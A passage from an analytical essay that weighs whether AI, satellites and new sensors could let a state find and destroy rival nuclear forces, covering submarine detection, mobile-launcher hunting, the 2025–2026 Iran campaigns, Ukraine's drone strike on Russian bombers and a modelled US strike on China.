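Perkovich would instead seek limits that don't cover the new technologies. He considers AI, cyber weapons and small drones unsuitable for arms control because rivals can't count or monitor them. But he thinks missiles and other weapons that physically destroy their targets remain the greater threat to nuclear forces, and states can limit those. Limiting missiles would also make a breakthrough in detection less useful. If an AI system locates 100 mobile launchers but the attacker has only 40 missiles to fire at them, at least 60 launchers survive,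 assuming each missile destroys at most one. The approach works less well against a cyberattack on the command network, which needs no missiles.

A book from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also argues that arms control should go beyond counting warheads and missiles to include measures that reduce the risk of accidents and reserve nuclear weapons for deterrence. Rivals that wanted an agreement could agree on such measures before knowing how well AI will find submarines.

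### Political will

Perkovich describes a chicken-and-egg problem. Officials and researchers would put more effort into working out what the technologies mean for the nuclear balance if American politicians were more willing to compromise, but politicians might find compromise easier if that work were already done. He thinks the lack of political will is the bigger problem, because the United States left major arms control treaties unratified even when its politics were less polarised.

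Messmer also calls a lack of political will the biggest barrier, and Péczeli wrote in 2024 that the conditions for arms control had been largely missing for fifteen years, so the problem began well before today's AI. Roberts places more of the blame on Moscow and Beijing. He thinks they don't want the kind of strategic stability that Washington has in mind, and that waiting for them to change their minds may do harm. He also assigns some blame to technology, though less, because military competition has spread into space and computer networks and made stability harder to define.

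Governments' stated reasons for refusing limits are mostly about politics and arsenal sizes. According to Messmer, China points to its much smaller arsenal, Russia blames Western support for Ukraine, and several American Republicans objected to extending a treaty that left China out. Governments don't always give their real reasons, so hopes for a new technology may still influence them in private. But if the stated reasons are even partly sincere, establishing what AI can do would not be enough to produce a treaty.

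## Whether missile submarines can be found

An attacker that destroyed all of a major power's silos, mobile launchers and bombers would still face its submarines at sea, and failing to destroy even one of them could be catastrophic.

### Why the sea hides submarines

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies have mostly hunted submarines by sound. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the hunter, but it gives only the direction of a sound and at best a rough distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo, so it has time to leave. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

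Detection ranges vary widely. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of how far away American listening systems could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 km wide and connects the East China Sea to the Pacific.

| Listening system | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

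Missile submarines on patrol usually move slowly. How easily they can be heard also depends on the water. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary a hundredfold between winter and summer, and near Hainan Island a small change in direction can alter the strength of an arriving sound by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

### One detection and a whole fleet

A sensor has to distinguish a submarine's faint signal from noise. Setting it to be more sensitive reduces the number of submarines it misses but increases the number of false alarms. Suppose a network divides 30 million square kilometres of ocean into squares 10 km across and checks each one every hour. If one check in 10,000 wrongly detects a submarine, the network raises 30 false alarms an hour while searching for perhaps ten submarines.

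A correct detection also goes out of date. Three hours later, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, and after a day, about 180,000. Tracking software joins successive detections into a path, but false alarms can form convincing paths too. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, for any given system, tracking can fail beyond a certain density of false alarms even with unlimited computing power.

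He also works through a hunt under conditions that strongly favour the hunters. Ten American attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines, look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea near the enemy's coast. The hunters know which fifth of the area each target is in. They detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms and meet no resistance.

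Two hunters could sweep one target's area in about 63 days, but a moving target may slip into water that they have already searched. The chance that they have found it after t days is therefore

1 − e^(−t/62.5)

The table applies this formula to Stefanick's example and to an area ten times larger, which is roughly the scale of American patrol areas.

| Search area | Detection range | All five found within 60 days | All five found within 180 days |
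|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million km² | 10 km | 9% | 75% |
| 3 million km² | 20 km | 45% | 98% |
| 30 million km² | 10 km | Under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 30 million km² | 20 km | 0.02% | 1.6% |

*The first row is Stefanick's own example, for which he gives about 10 and 77 per cent.*

These figures still understate the difficulty, because an attacker would have to keep following the first submarine it found until it had found the last. Stefanick thinks the most plausible method is to trail every submarine continuously, starting in peacetime. That would occupy a large share of America's roughly 50 attack submarines, which would have many other tasks in a war.

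### AI and passive sonar

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and he describes the gains as "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. His conclusion applies to fleets that are survivable today, which might not include China's.

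AI can learn to recognise a submarine's sound in recordings where older software would miss it. According to Stefanick, the most successful systems combine neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with knowledge of ocean physics. They still perform worse when the submarine's sound is faint compared with the background noise, and nobody has published a comprehensive test of how well they work in changing conditions. Faster progress in AI would improve these systems sooner, but the sound that reaches the sensor would still limit what they can detect.

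The defender may benefit more. It can record its own coastal waters continuously and often knows which vessels were there, so it has better data for training AI. It can also play recordings of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers to create false targets.

Gradual progress in detection could still matter a great deal against some fleets. In the table, doubling the detection range raises the chance of finding all five coastal submarines within 60 days from 9 per cent to 45 per cent, but the chance stays negligible in the larger area.

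### Magnetic sensors

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and navies have used this to find submarines since the Second World War. Quantum sensors can measure smaller distortions, but this adds little range, as Coy (2025) shows in an MIT undergraduate thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive can detect a submarine only a little over twice as far away.

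One current detector already uses quantum effects, and its manufacturer claims a range of 1.2 km. Coy puts the upper limit for the near future at about 10 km, if natural magnetic noise doesn't interfere. But he also cites work on an airborne sensor in which the noise left after processing was about 100 times as strong as the weakest signal his estimate assumes a sensor can detect. With that much noise, his formula gives a range of less than 3 km.

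Coy repeats an estimate that making the oceans fully transparent would take about a million floating sensors, each with a range of 10 km. That many would cover nearly all of the world's oceans. Covering 30 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 sensors with that range, or more than a million with a range of less than 3 km.

China is pursuing the technology anyway. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, his February testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) mentions a Chinese quantum magnetic sensor that researchers tested on a drone. He says tracking submarines with such sensors would require a huge network in places like the Taiwan Strait.

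### Satellites

Satellites could cover the ocean much faster, which is why Pimpale's proposal relies on them. Radar doesn't penetrate far into seawater, so a radar satellite would have to look for traces of the submarine's wake on the surface. American and Soviet scientists worked on this for decades. Stefanick quotes a Chinese simulation in which radar could identify a wake in suitable conditions, but the chance of detection fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol move slowly and stay deep. Stefanick found no evidence that satellite radar could detect them reliably without many false alarms.

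Lasers can penetrate seawater. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Australian National University, reports that a Chinese marine laboratory aims to pinpoint submarines as deep as 500 metres with satellite lasers. This would be demanding, according to Stefanick's calculation. A satellite moves at about 7 km a second and might need to hit a submarine 10 metres wide with three pulses to detect it. That requires about 2,000 pulses a second, so at one joule per pulse the laser would need a power of 2 kilowatts.

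The satellite could scan about 6,000 square kilometres a day if its beam covered a strip 10 metres wide. Checking 30 million square kilometres once a day would take about 5,000 such beams, all constantly over the patrol area. Putting more beams on each satellite would reduce the number of satellites but require more power. Clouds would block many of the pulses, and any other object about 10 metres across could cause a false alarm.

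### Underwater drones

An underwater drone could follow a submarine instead of repeatedly searching for it. Stefanick assumes that drones would run out of energy and have to hand over the pursuit to one another. If they could signal over 10 km, they would have to be spaced 10 km apart in a grid, which would take about 100,000 drones to cover 10 million square kilometres. Even a 10 km range is optimistic, because a signal loud enough to travel that far might alert the submarine.

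Chinese drones may already weaken the assumption that one drone lacks the energy to follow a submarine for long without a relay. Horowitz reports that China is testing two designs about 40 metres long and lists a range of 18,500 km. At 10 km/h, a drone with that range could travel for 77 days.

A drone trailing a submarine would still have to stay quiet and keep up. Passive sonar mainly gives a target's direction, so the drone has to manoeuvre faster than the submarine to work out its distance. Many long-range drones rely on diesel engines, which are noisy. Stefanick expects that a nuclear-powered drone quiet enough for the job would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine and do less. AI may solve autonomous navigation sooner than he expected in 2025, but it would not remove the need for a quiet source of energy.

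### Why protection may improve faster

Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", defended seas near their coasts. Stefanick argues that new technology helps the defender of a bastion more than the intruder. The defender can connect seabed sensors to the shore by cable, recharge its drones nearby and use active sonar freely, because it has less need to hide. An intruding attack submarine has to avoid detection by these systems while listening for a quiet target.

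The longer an intruder searches for a missile submarine, the more time the defender has to find the intruder. If the defender's sensors detect the intruder at three times the rate at which the intruder finds its target, the defender will succeed first in three cases out of four. Adding sensors improves those odds. If the intruder finds a missile submarine and follows it, the submarine can lead it past hidden sensors. Decoys also prolong the search. Russia has advertised an underwater drone with a range of 1,400 km that can imitate a submarine.

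This argument is based more on geography than on detailed cost estimates, and it doesn't apply in the same way to American missile submarines, which rely on the size of the open ocean to stay hidden. But the 20-year forecast that Winter-Levy cites covers all three countries' submarines.

### The Australian forecast

Bradbury and colleagues judged that the oceans were likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. They chose that date because submarines entering service from the 2030s will still be at sea then. They thought progress in hiding submarines would lower the probability of detection only from "very likely" to "likely".

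Their study began with a two-day workshop in May 2019. Participants identified developments that could affect detection, such as better autonomous vehicles, better underwater communication and a state's ability to combine its sensors into one network. They gave each development two possible outcomes, each with a starting probability of 50 per cent. They then judged how strongly each development would influence the others, with "likely" meaning about 75 per cent, and assessed the evidence for each. Software combined these judgements using subjective logic, a method that records both a probability and how uncertain it is.

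In such a model, the experts' assumptions about how developments combine can affect the result as much as their forecasts do, and deserve as much scrutiny. As an illustration, suppose three independent developments each have a 75 per cent chance of happening. If transparency requires all three, its chance is at most 42 per cent. But if each counts as separate evidence that would on its own raise an initial 50 per cent estimate to 75 per cent, the three together raise it to 96 per cent.

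Elizabeth Williams, in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, says that the model she helped build is "inherently subjective" and that new evidence may change its answer. Bradbury, the study's lead author, had reached a similar view before the workshop. In *New Submarines or Billion Dollar Coffins?* (2017), he predicted that the oceans would more likely than not become effectively transparent within 20 years. The later study's result is therefore less independent of his earlier opinion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

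The Australian study also addressed an easier question than Stefanick did. It called an ocean transparent if sensors could detect a large object such as a submarine, whereas Stefanick considered whether an enemy could keep track of several submarines while the defender interfered. The study described the ocean as "homogeneous and static" compared with a submarine, which is hard to reconcile with Stefanick's examples of changing noise and sound transmission.

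However, the study allows for discoveries that nobody can yet specify, which an analysis of known sensors can't rule out. Both conclusions could be right if navies can detect many submarines by the 2050s but can't track whole fleets in the 2040s. For the next two decades, Stefanick's and Sanchez's work is the better guide because it examines particular technologies.

Predictions that the oceans will become transparent also have a poor record. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes repeated "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s. But the American navy was having real success against Soviet submarines at the time.

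### The Cold War window

Austin Long and Brendan Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that forces meant for retaliation have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe. Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to threaten the United States from the Atlantic.

American seabed microphones used a layer of the ocean where sound travels slowly. Sound moves faster in the warmer water above this layer and in the high-pressure water below it, so it bends back towards the layer and can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. The microphones gave a rough location to American attack submarines, which sometimes followed a Soviet submarine for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, at least three American submarines collided with the submarines they were trailing.

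The advantage shrank in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines with missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet waters. These waters were often too shallow for the sound layer to help, and the Soviet navy could defend them. Later Soviet attack submarines were also much quieter. According to the Naval Submarine League, the US Navy responded by developing active sonar and other methods that didn't depend on a submarine's own noise.

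The United States lost its ability to trail submarines gradually. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". His confidence is strong evidence of what American commanders believed, but no war tested that belief. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

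The American advantage in tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War depended on noisy submarines, a narrow route and good intelligence. A country hunting American submarines today lacks the first two, but good intelligence is harder to rule out. The United States reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables, which revealed the timing and tactics of patrols. Sonar's physical limits don't apply to this kind of information, so AI that helped a state break into or interpret naval communications might expose submarines that its sensors couldn't find.

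### American and Chinese submarines

Among the major powers, China has the missile submarines that most resemble the Soviet fleet of that period. In 2009, US naval intelligence rated its Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. Horowitz says the Chinese navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance. But a retired American naval intelligence officer, quoted by Stefanick, told Congress in 2018 that the Chinese submarines were not loud enough to find with high certainty once a crisis had begun. The officer wanted the US Navy to follow each one from the start of its patrol.

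This weakness may not last. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, expects the next class, Type 096, to be China's first truly survivable missile submarine. China has also fitted its current submarines with a missile with a range of about 10,000 km, which can reach most of the continental United States from suitable waters. These submarines may therefore be able to stay closer to China, as the Soviet Deltas stayed closer to the Soviet Union.

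China is also trying to find American submarines. Horowitz describes a planned "Transparent Ocean" network with five layers:

- listening arrays and observatories on the seabed
- buoys that relay data
- ships and aircraft
- satellites
- AI to combine the data, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain"

Much of the network is still being researched or prototyped. Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent, mainly because underwater communication is difficult, but he doesn't rule out a breakthrough.

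Erickson is mainly worried about the risk to American attack submarines near Taiwan and within the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines. He says China is still much less able to hunt submarines beyond the chain. American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, so even a successful Chinese coastal network would leave most of them out of reach.

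Such a network could make China's missile submarines safer by keeping American attack submarines away. Clark and Walton, two American defence analysts, warn that new defences are already making it harder for American attack submarines to reach their targets. Losing that access would put the United States at a disadvantage in a conventional war. It would also make a disarming strike on China harder and give China less reason to fear one.

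### What would change the answer

The most convincing evidence of a breakthrough would be a trial in which a navy tracked several quiet missile submarines for weeks, at their normal patrol speeds and depths, in different seas and with few false alarms. The submarines' crews would have to be free to use decoys and jamming. A navy could run such a trial on its own submarines. A single detection at 20 or 30 km would be much weaker evidence, although it would worry a state with only one submarine at sea more than a state with several.

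A navy would probably keep such a trial secret, so other governments would have to look for indirect signs. Winter-Levy considers a software breakthrough harder to notice than new construction. The first sign of one might be attack submarines repeatedly turning up close behind missile submarines that should have been alone.

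## Whether mobile missiles and bombers can be found and destroyed

Mobile missile launchers are large vehicles that satellites can photograph, unlike submerged submarines, and a nuclear explosion a few kilometres away can destroy them. A launcher can survive if it moves before a weapon arrives or if the attacker mistakes another vehicle for it. By 2020 the United States, Russia and China were all sharply increasing their spending on finding such launchers, according to *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a study from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States. The study warned that this could lead to arms races, since a state can offset better tracking by building more missiles.

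### The age of the picture

A satellite picture shows where a launcher was, but the launcher can keep moving while analysts study the picture, commanders decide and a missile flies. If it can drive in any direction at speeds up to v, after time t it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(vt)², so doubling the delay quadruples the area.

The table assumes a launcher that drives at 40 km/h, a missile that takes 15 minutes to arrive, and warheads that each destroy any launcher within 3 km.

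| Age of the latest picture | Time to analyse it | Launcher could be anywhere within | Warheads needed to cover the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 70 km | 545 |
| 1 hour | 1 minute | 51 km | 286 |
| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 33 km | 124 |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 14 km | 22 |
| Live | 1 minute | 11 km | 13 |

*Illustrative minimum figures. Real attacks would need more, because the circles of destruction overlap.*

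AI image analysis shortens the time in the second column. Faster analysis cuts the number of warheads by about half when the latest picture is an hour old, and by more than four-fifths when it is five minutes old. AI is therefore most useful to an attacker that already has many satellites.

AI could also shrink the area by working out where a launcher is unlikely to be, because heavy vehicles need firm ground and strong bridges, and crews have habits. If software could rule out nine-tenths of the circle in the fourth row, three warheads might be enough instead of 22. Crews can vary their habits, but they have little control over which bridges can carry their vehicles.

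An attacker with a very large arsenal can manage with worse information. Li (2007) concluded in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* that China's DF-31 missiles were not guaranteed to survive a nuclear attack because the United States had so many weapons. He also questioned whether a planned American radar system could follow the missiles persistently.

### Watching from orbit

Satellite photography has become much cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes 21 commercial SkySat satellites, costing less than $5 million each, that together can photograph a given place six times a day on average. Their operator plans to have 30. But the cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which coincide for only about 30 per cent of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine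 bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four would have been visible at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

Radar works at night and through cloud. Imaging radar produces pictures of the ground, while moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight change in frequency of their echoes. A launcher that stops disappears from moving-target radar, so the attacker needs both. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites, costing $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, could take detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have required 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion.

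Small radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million, but each can search only about a hundredth of the area that one of those large satellites would have. Searching the same area would therefore take about a hundred small satellites, costing $500 million to $1 billion in total. The price of searching has fallen much less than the price of a satellite, although hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch continuously.

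*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, estimates that tracking launchers by radar would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and that the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald designed several sets of satellites and ran repeated simulations with random variations to see how often they would detect a launcher. He then modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, worked out how to cover the resulting areas with explosions, and applied the method to attacks on a major nuclear power and a weaker one.

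The United States could afford that over a decade or two. MacDonald doubts that such a system would threaten mobile missiles, mainly because countermeasures are cheap or already available. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he argued that other scholars underestimate mobile missiles because they implicitly assume that crews will operate them badly. He thinks simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect launchers today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in service, can protect them into the near future. His conclusion applies to a competent force, so one with poor habits may be much easier to find.

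### Telling a launcher from a truck

Fetter and Sankaran note that even if software mistook only one in 10,000 other vehicles for a launcher, it could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. If the attacker needed 13 warheads per target, as in the last row of the table, it would use about 1,300 for every launcher it destroyed.

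A second sensor with the same error rate would leave only about one false target for every 100 launchers, if its errors were independent of the first sensor's. But a truck that resembles a launcher to one sensor may well resemble one to the next, and a defender can create such resemblances deliberately. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary freight truck from the outside. Even the sharpest satellite picture could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real freight trucks.

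Radio signals can also reveal a launcher, because several satellites together can locate the source of a transmission. To reduce this risk, crews can use landlines, send very short bursts or communicate by laser. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to help hide launchers by producing convincing false messages, which hundreds of cheap transmitters could broadcast for each real one.

In an experiment reported in 2021, the US Air Force trained a program to recognise missiles using images of a single missile seen at an angle. When it had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a 90 per cent success rate. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to current systems. The harder problem is that a rival can keep its best decoys and disguises out of its peacetime exercises,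 so the attacker's software would first encounter them during the strike.

### The Scud hunt

The best-known attempt to hunt mobile launchers in war failed. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the American-led coalition sent aircraft to destroy the launchers. According to figures in Atlantic Council (2017), aircraft flew some 2,400 sorties over suspected launch sites in western Iraq. Coalition forces saw 42 of the 88 launches, but aircraft got close enough to release weapons in only eight cases, and the coalition did not confirm destroying any launchers.

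Coalition forces missed just over half the launches. When they did see one, they were too late four times out of five. Because aircrews were looking for the plume of a missile taking off, even a perfect response would have destroyed only launchers that had already fired. Destroying those launchers can reduce later attacks in a conventional war, but a disarming strike has to find launchers before they fire.

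Austin Long and Brendan Green argued in 2014 that the Scud hunt was a poor guide to nuclear war because the intelligence and the stakes were so different. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the nuclear project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), agrees and considers Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran a closer example.

### Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, commanders, air defences and missile forces on 13 June 2025, and the war lasted 12 days. Israel says it destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in the next waves.

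Israel prepared for years and smuggled attack drones into Iran. About 200 fighter aircraft took part in the opening attack, according to FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*. Israel quickly gained control of the air over the key parts of Iran and lost no crewed aircraft. Armed drones then stayed over those areas throughout the war and sometimes found launchers shortly before the launchers fired. An armed drone overhead removes most of the delay in the table because the weapon is already there when the operator sees the launcher.

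Satellites probably did less of the tracking. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025) says Israeli satellites photographed tens of millions of square kilometres during the operation. If the total was 20 million, that is about one picture a day of each part of Iran. Daily pictures can reveal a missile base but can't show the route of a launcher that has left it.

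If Israel's figure is right, it destroyed an average of about 3 per cent of the remaining launchers each day. This was much better than in 1991, but two-thirds of the launchers were left at the end.

### How many launchers Iran lost in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and fought until a ceasefire on 7 April. Early in the war, the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann wrote for CEPA, an American policy centre, that the hunt for Iran's missile launchers appeared to be succeeding again. The Israeli air force said it alone had destroyed over 300 launchers. Hoffmann credited drones that flew over Iran almost unopposed, prewar intelligence, and Iran's decision to keep its missiles in large underground bunkers, whose exits drones could watch.

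Later estimates were much less impressive. They come from a Bloomberg report relayed by The Express Tribune in *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), and from New York Times and Washington Post articles that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* and *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months*.

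| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Israeli air force | Over 300 launchers destroyed by Israel alone |
| 12 March | Israeli military officials | About two-thirds of launchers destroyed |
| 13 March | Two Western assessments | 60% destroyed |
| Early April | US intelligence | More than half still intact |
| May | US intelligence | About 70 to 75% still in Iran's possession |

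The White House rejected the May assessments and insisted that the war had crushed Iran's military. But the estimates may conflict less than they seem to, because "destroyed" can cover several conditions. A truly destroyed launcher will never fire again. A suppressed launcher survives but can't fire for now, perhaps because rubble blocks its tunnel, a drone is waiting outside or its commanders are saving it. A damaged launcher may look like a wreck from the air but return to service after repairs.

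Suppose Iran began with 100 launchers, and the attacks destroyed 30 and trapped or damaged another 35. In March, an officer could count 65 out of action. If Iran then dug out or repaired all 35, an analyst in May would count 70 available. The actual split between destroyed launchers and trapped or damaged ones is unknown, and some of the gap between the March and May counts may come from hits on decoys, double counting or new launchers.

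There is good evidence that the attacks trapped many launchers. American commanders had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China or North Korea, so they often sealed the entrances of underground sites instead of destroying what was inside. By May, Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of these sites. A US official said Iran had repaired some damaged missiles, though he did not mention launchers.

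Suppression achieved a lot in the short term. CSIS's *Epic Fury* (2026) reports General Dan Caine's statement on 4 March that Iranian ballistic missile fire had fallen by 86 per cent from the war's early days. But a fall in launches can't show how many launchers are left. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Iran might be preserving its launchers by firing more slowly and relying more on drones. A nuclear power needs only a few launches to retaliate, so an attacker that has sealed a launcher in a tunnel must still destroy it before its crew can dig it out.

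In November, American intelligence could say only that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 ballistic missiles. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that officials had low confidence in the estimate because it was hard to track which missiles were in storage or ready to fire. *Has Iran's surviving missile arsenal changed Trump's war calculations?* (Stephen N R, 2026) quotes a Western official as saying that Iran might also be making up to 50 more a month. A nuclear power would have fewer missiles, and spies would pay more attention to them. Still, an attacker whose estimate spans a range of 1,000 missiles can't know when it has destroyed them all.

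### What AI contributed in Iran

AI made the 2026 campaign faster. The American military used the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sensors, marks possible targets in images and helps officers choose weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Maven also helps with a shortage of analysts. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar said that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures, so keeping up would take about 31,000 people.

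Few of these accounts deal specifically with mobile launchers. The clearest exception is *Shaping the new battlefield*, from the Israeli news site ynet, which describes a system called Tashan that locates launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after they fire. Such a system could have fixed the slow response that was one of the main problems in 1991, but it doesn't find launchers that have stayed hidden.

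An Israeli officer told All Israel News that AI-processed data had supported missions against Iranian missiles, but did not explain how. All Israel News' *Israeli drones exposed hidden Iranian missile sites in June war* reports Elbit's claim that its Hermes 900 drones located dozens of hidden launchers during the 2025 war. Elbit sells the drones, and its claim is about them rather than AI.

None of these sources gives the number of launchers that AI found and human analysts would have missed. The public evidence therefore suggests that AI's contribution was speed, which helped two air forces that already controlled the sky process more information and attack more targets. Armed drones, years of spying and Iran's reliance on known bunkers probably explain most of the success in finding launchers.

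### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones hidden in cargo trucks. The operation took 18 months to prepare. Ukraine claimed to have hit about 40 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers. CSIS cites expert estimates that the attack may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. The share is high partly because many of Russia's other strategic bombers were not fit to fly.

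That week, American officials gave Reuters a lower estimate of up to 20 aircraft hit and about 10 destroyed. Kristensen and Korda still counted about 60 nuclear-capable Russian bombers in 2026. The loss was serious, and Russia will struggle to replace the aircraft, but much of its bomber force survived.

The drones were only partly autonomous. President Zelensky said 117 took part, each with its own operator. Ukraine's security service said some drones switched to AI guidance along a planned route after losing their signal. People had chosen the targets in advance, and a parked bomber is far easier to recognise than a disguised launcher on a road.

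The attack revealed a weakness in bases more than an advance in detection. Anyone with satellite pictures could see the aircraft standing in the open, and launching the drones from nearby trucks gave the defenders almost no warning. CSIS says American bombers also severely lack protection. Shelters, local defences and moving aircraft to other airfields in a crisis would help. A nuclear attacker who raided bombers with drones would also alert the crews of submarines and mobile launchers.

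### A modelled strike on China

China has rapidly enlarged its nuclear force, but the CSIS analysis argues that much of it would not survive an American first strike. The analysis applies a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to China's forces in 2025 and to a projected force in 2035.

| Part of the Chinese force | Expected survivors |
|---|---|
| Silo missiles, 2025 | None |
| Silo missiles, 2035, with every new silo loaded | At most 2 to 3 |
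| Mobile launchers in peacetime | Very few |
| Mobile launchers on high alert, 2030s | At most 22, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

The silo results assume that American submarine-launched warheads are very accurate and that China doesn't launch on warning. CSIS says China had only three early-warning satellites, too few for a mature launch-on-warning system. If China can detect an attack and alert its commanders within minutes, as the US Defense Department now believes, it could launch many of its silo-based missiles before the warheads arrive. Even if it doesn't launch on warning, China might still be able to retaliate. If two or three missiles survive on average and each missile's survival is independent of the others, the chance that at least one survives is between 86 and 95 per cent.

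For mobile launchers, the model assumes that China would send them to underground sites in a crisis, giving American surveillance several opportunities to detect them. The detection probabilities come from Wu's earlier study, and the forecast for the 2030s also assumes that American surveillance keeps improving. CSIS expects launchers in peacetime to remain very vulnerable unless China significantly changes how it disperses them. This is compatible with MacDonald's optimism, because he assessed how well launchers could hide, while the model is based on how China is expected to operate them. China could probably improve its result substantially by changing its crews' habits.

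Twenty-two launchers would be a small remnant of a large force, but each of their warheads would yield 425 kilotons, enough to devastate a city. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 30 such warheads, a missile defence would need about a 99.6 per cent chance of stopping each one.

CSIS warns that trying to exploit China's weakness would be dangerous. The United States would have to keep perhaps half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and a strike on China would use up too many of the rest. It would also need conventional missiles, but these can't reach silos deep inside China and might already be depleted by a war over Taiwan. Such depletion looks realistic after the war with Iran, in which American forces fired about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, nearly as many as they had left afterwards, and more than 1,000 Tomahawks, about ten times what the Pentagon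 buys in a year. The United States also controlled the air over Iran, which it couldn't count on doing over China.

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) found that China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike was also far from assured against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010, yet neither country attacked. Wu concludes that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence and relies on its rivals' uncertainty. Even if a model predicts that few weapons would survive a first strike, it doesn't follow that a rival would launch one.

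### From a campaign of weeks to a strike of minutes

Judging by the campaigns against Iran may underestimate what a nuclear attacker could do in some respects. A conventional bomb has to hit a launcher or land very close to destroy it, while a nuclear warhead can miss by kilometres and still do so. Nuclear weapons could also destroy some of the underground sites that American forces could only seal. In the peacetime surprise attack that Pimpale describes, the attacker might not need to track launchers at all.

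In other respects the campaigns make the task look easier than it would be. Israel and the United States had weeks to learn from mistakes, return to missed targets and wait for launchers to reveal themselves by firing. Finding a launcher on the ninth day is a success in a conventional campaign, but in a nuclear war that launcher would have had nine days to fire. Israeli and American drones could also circle over Iran because its air defences had collapsed. An attacker could not destroy Russian or Chinese air defences first without starting the war and losing surprise. And because Iran had no nuclear weapons, the attackers could accept failing to destroy hundreds of launchers.

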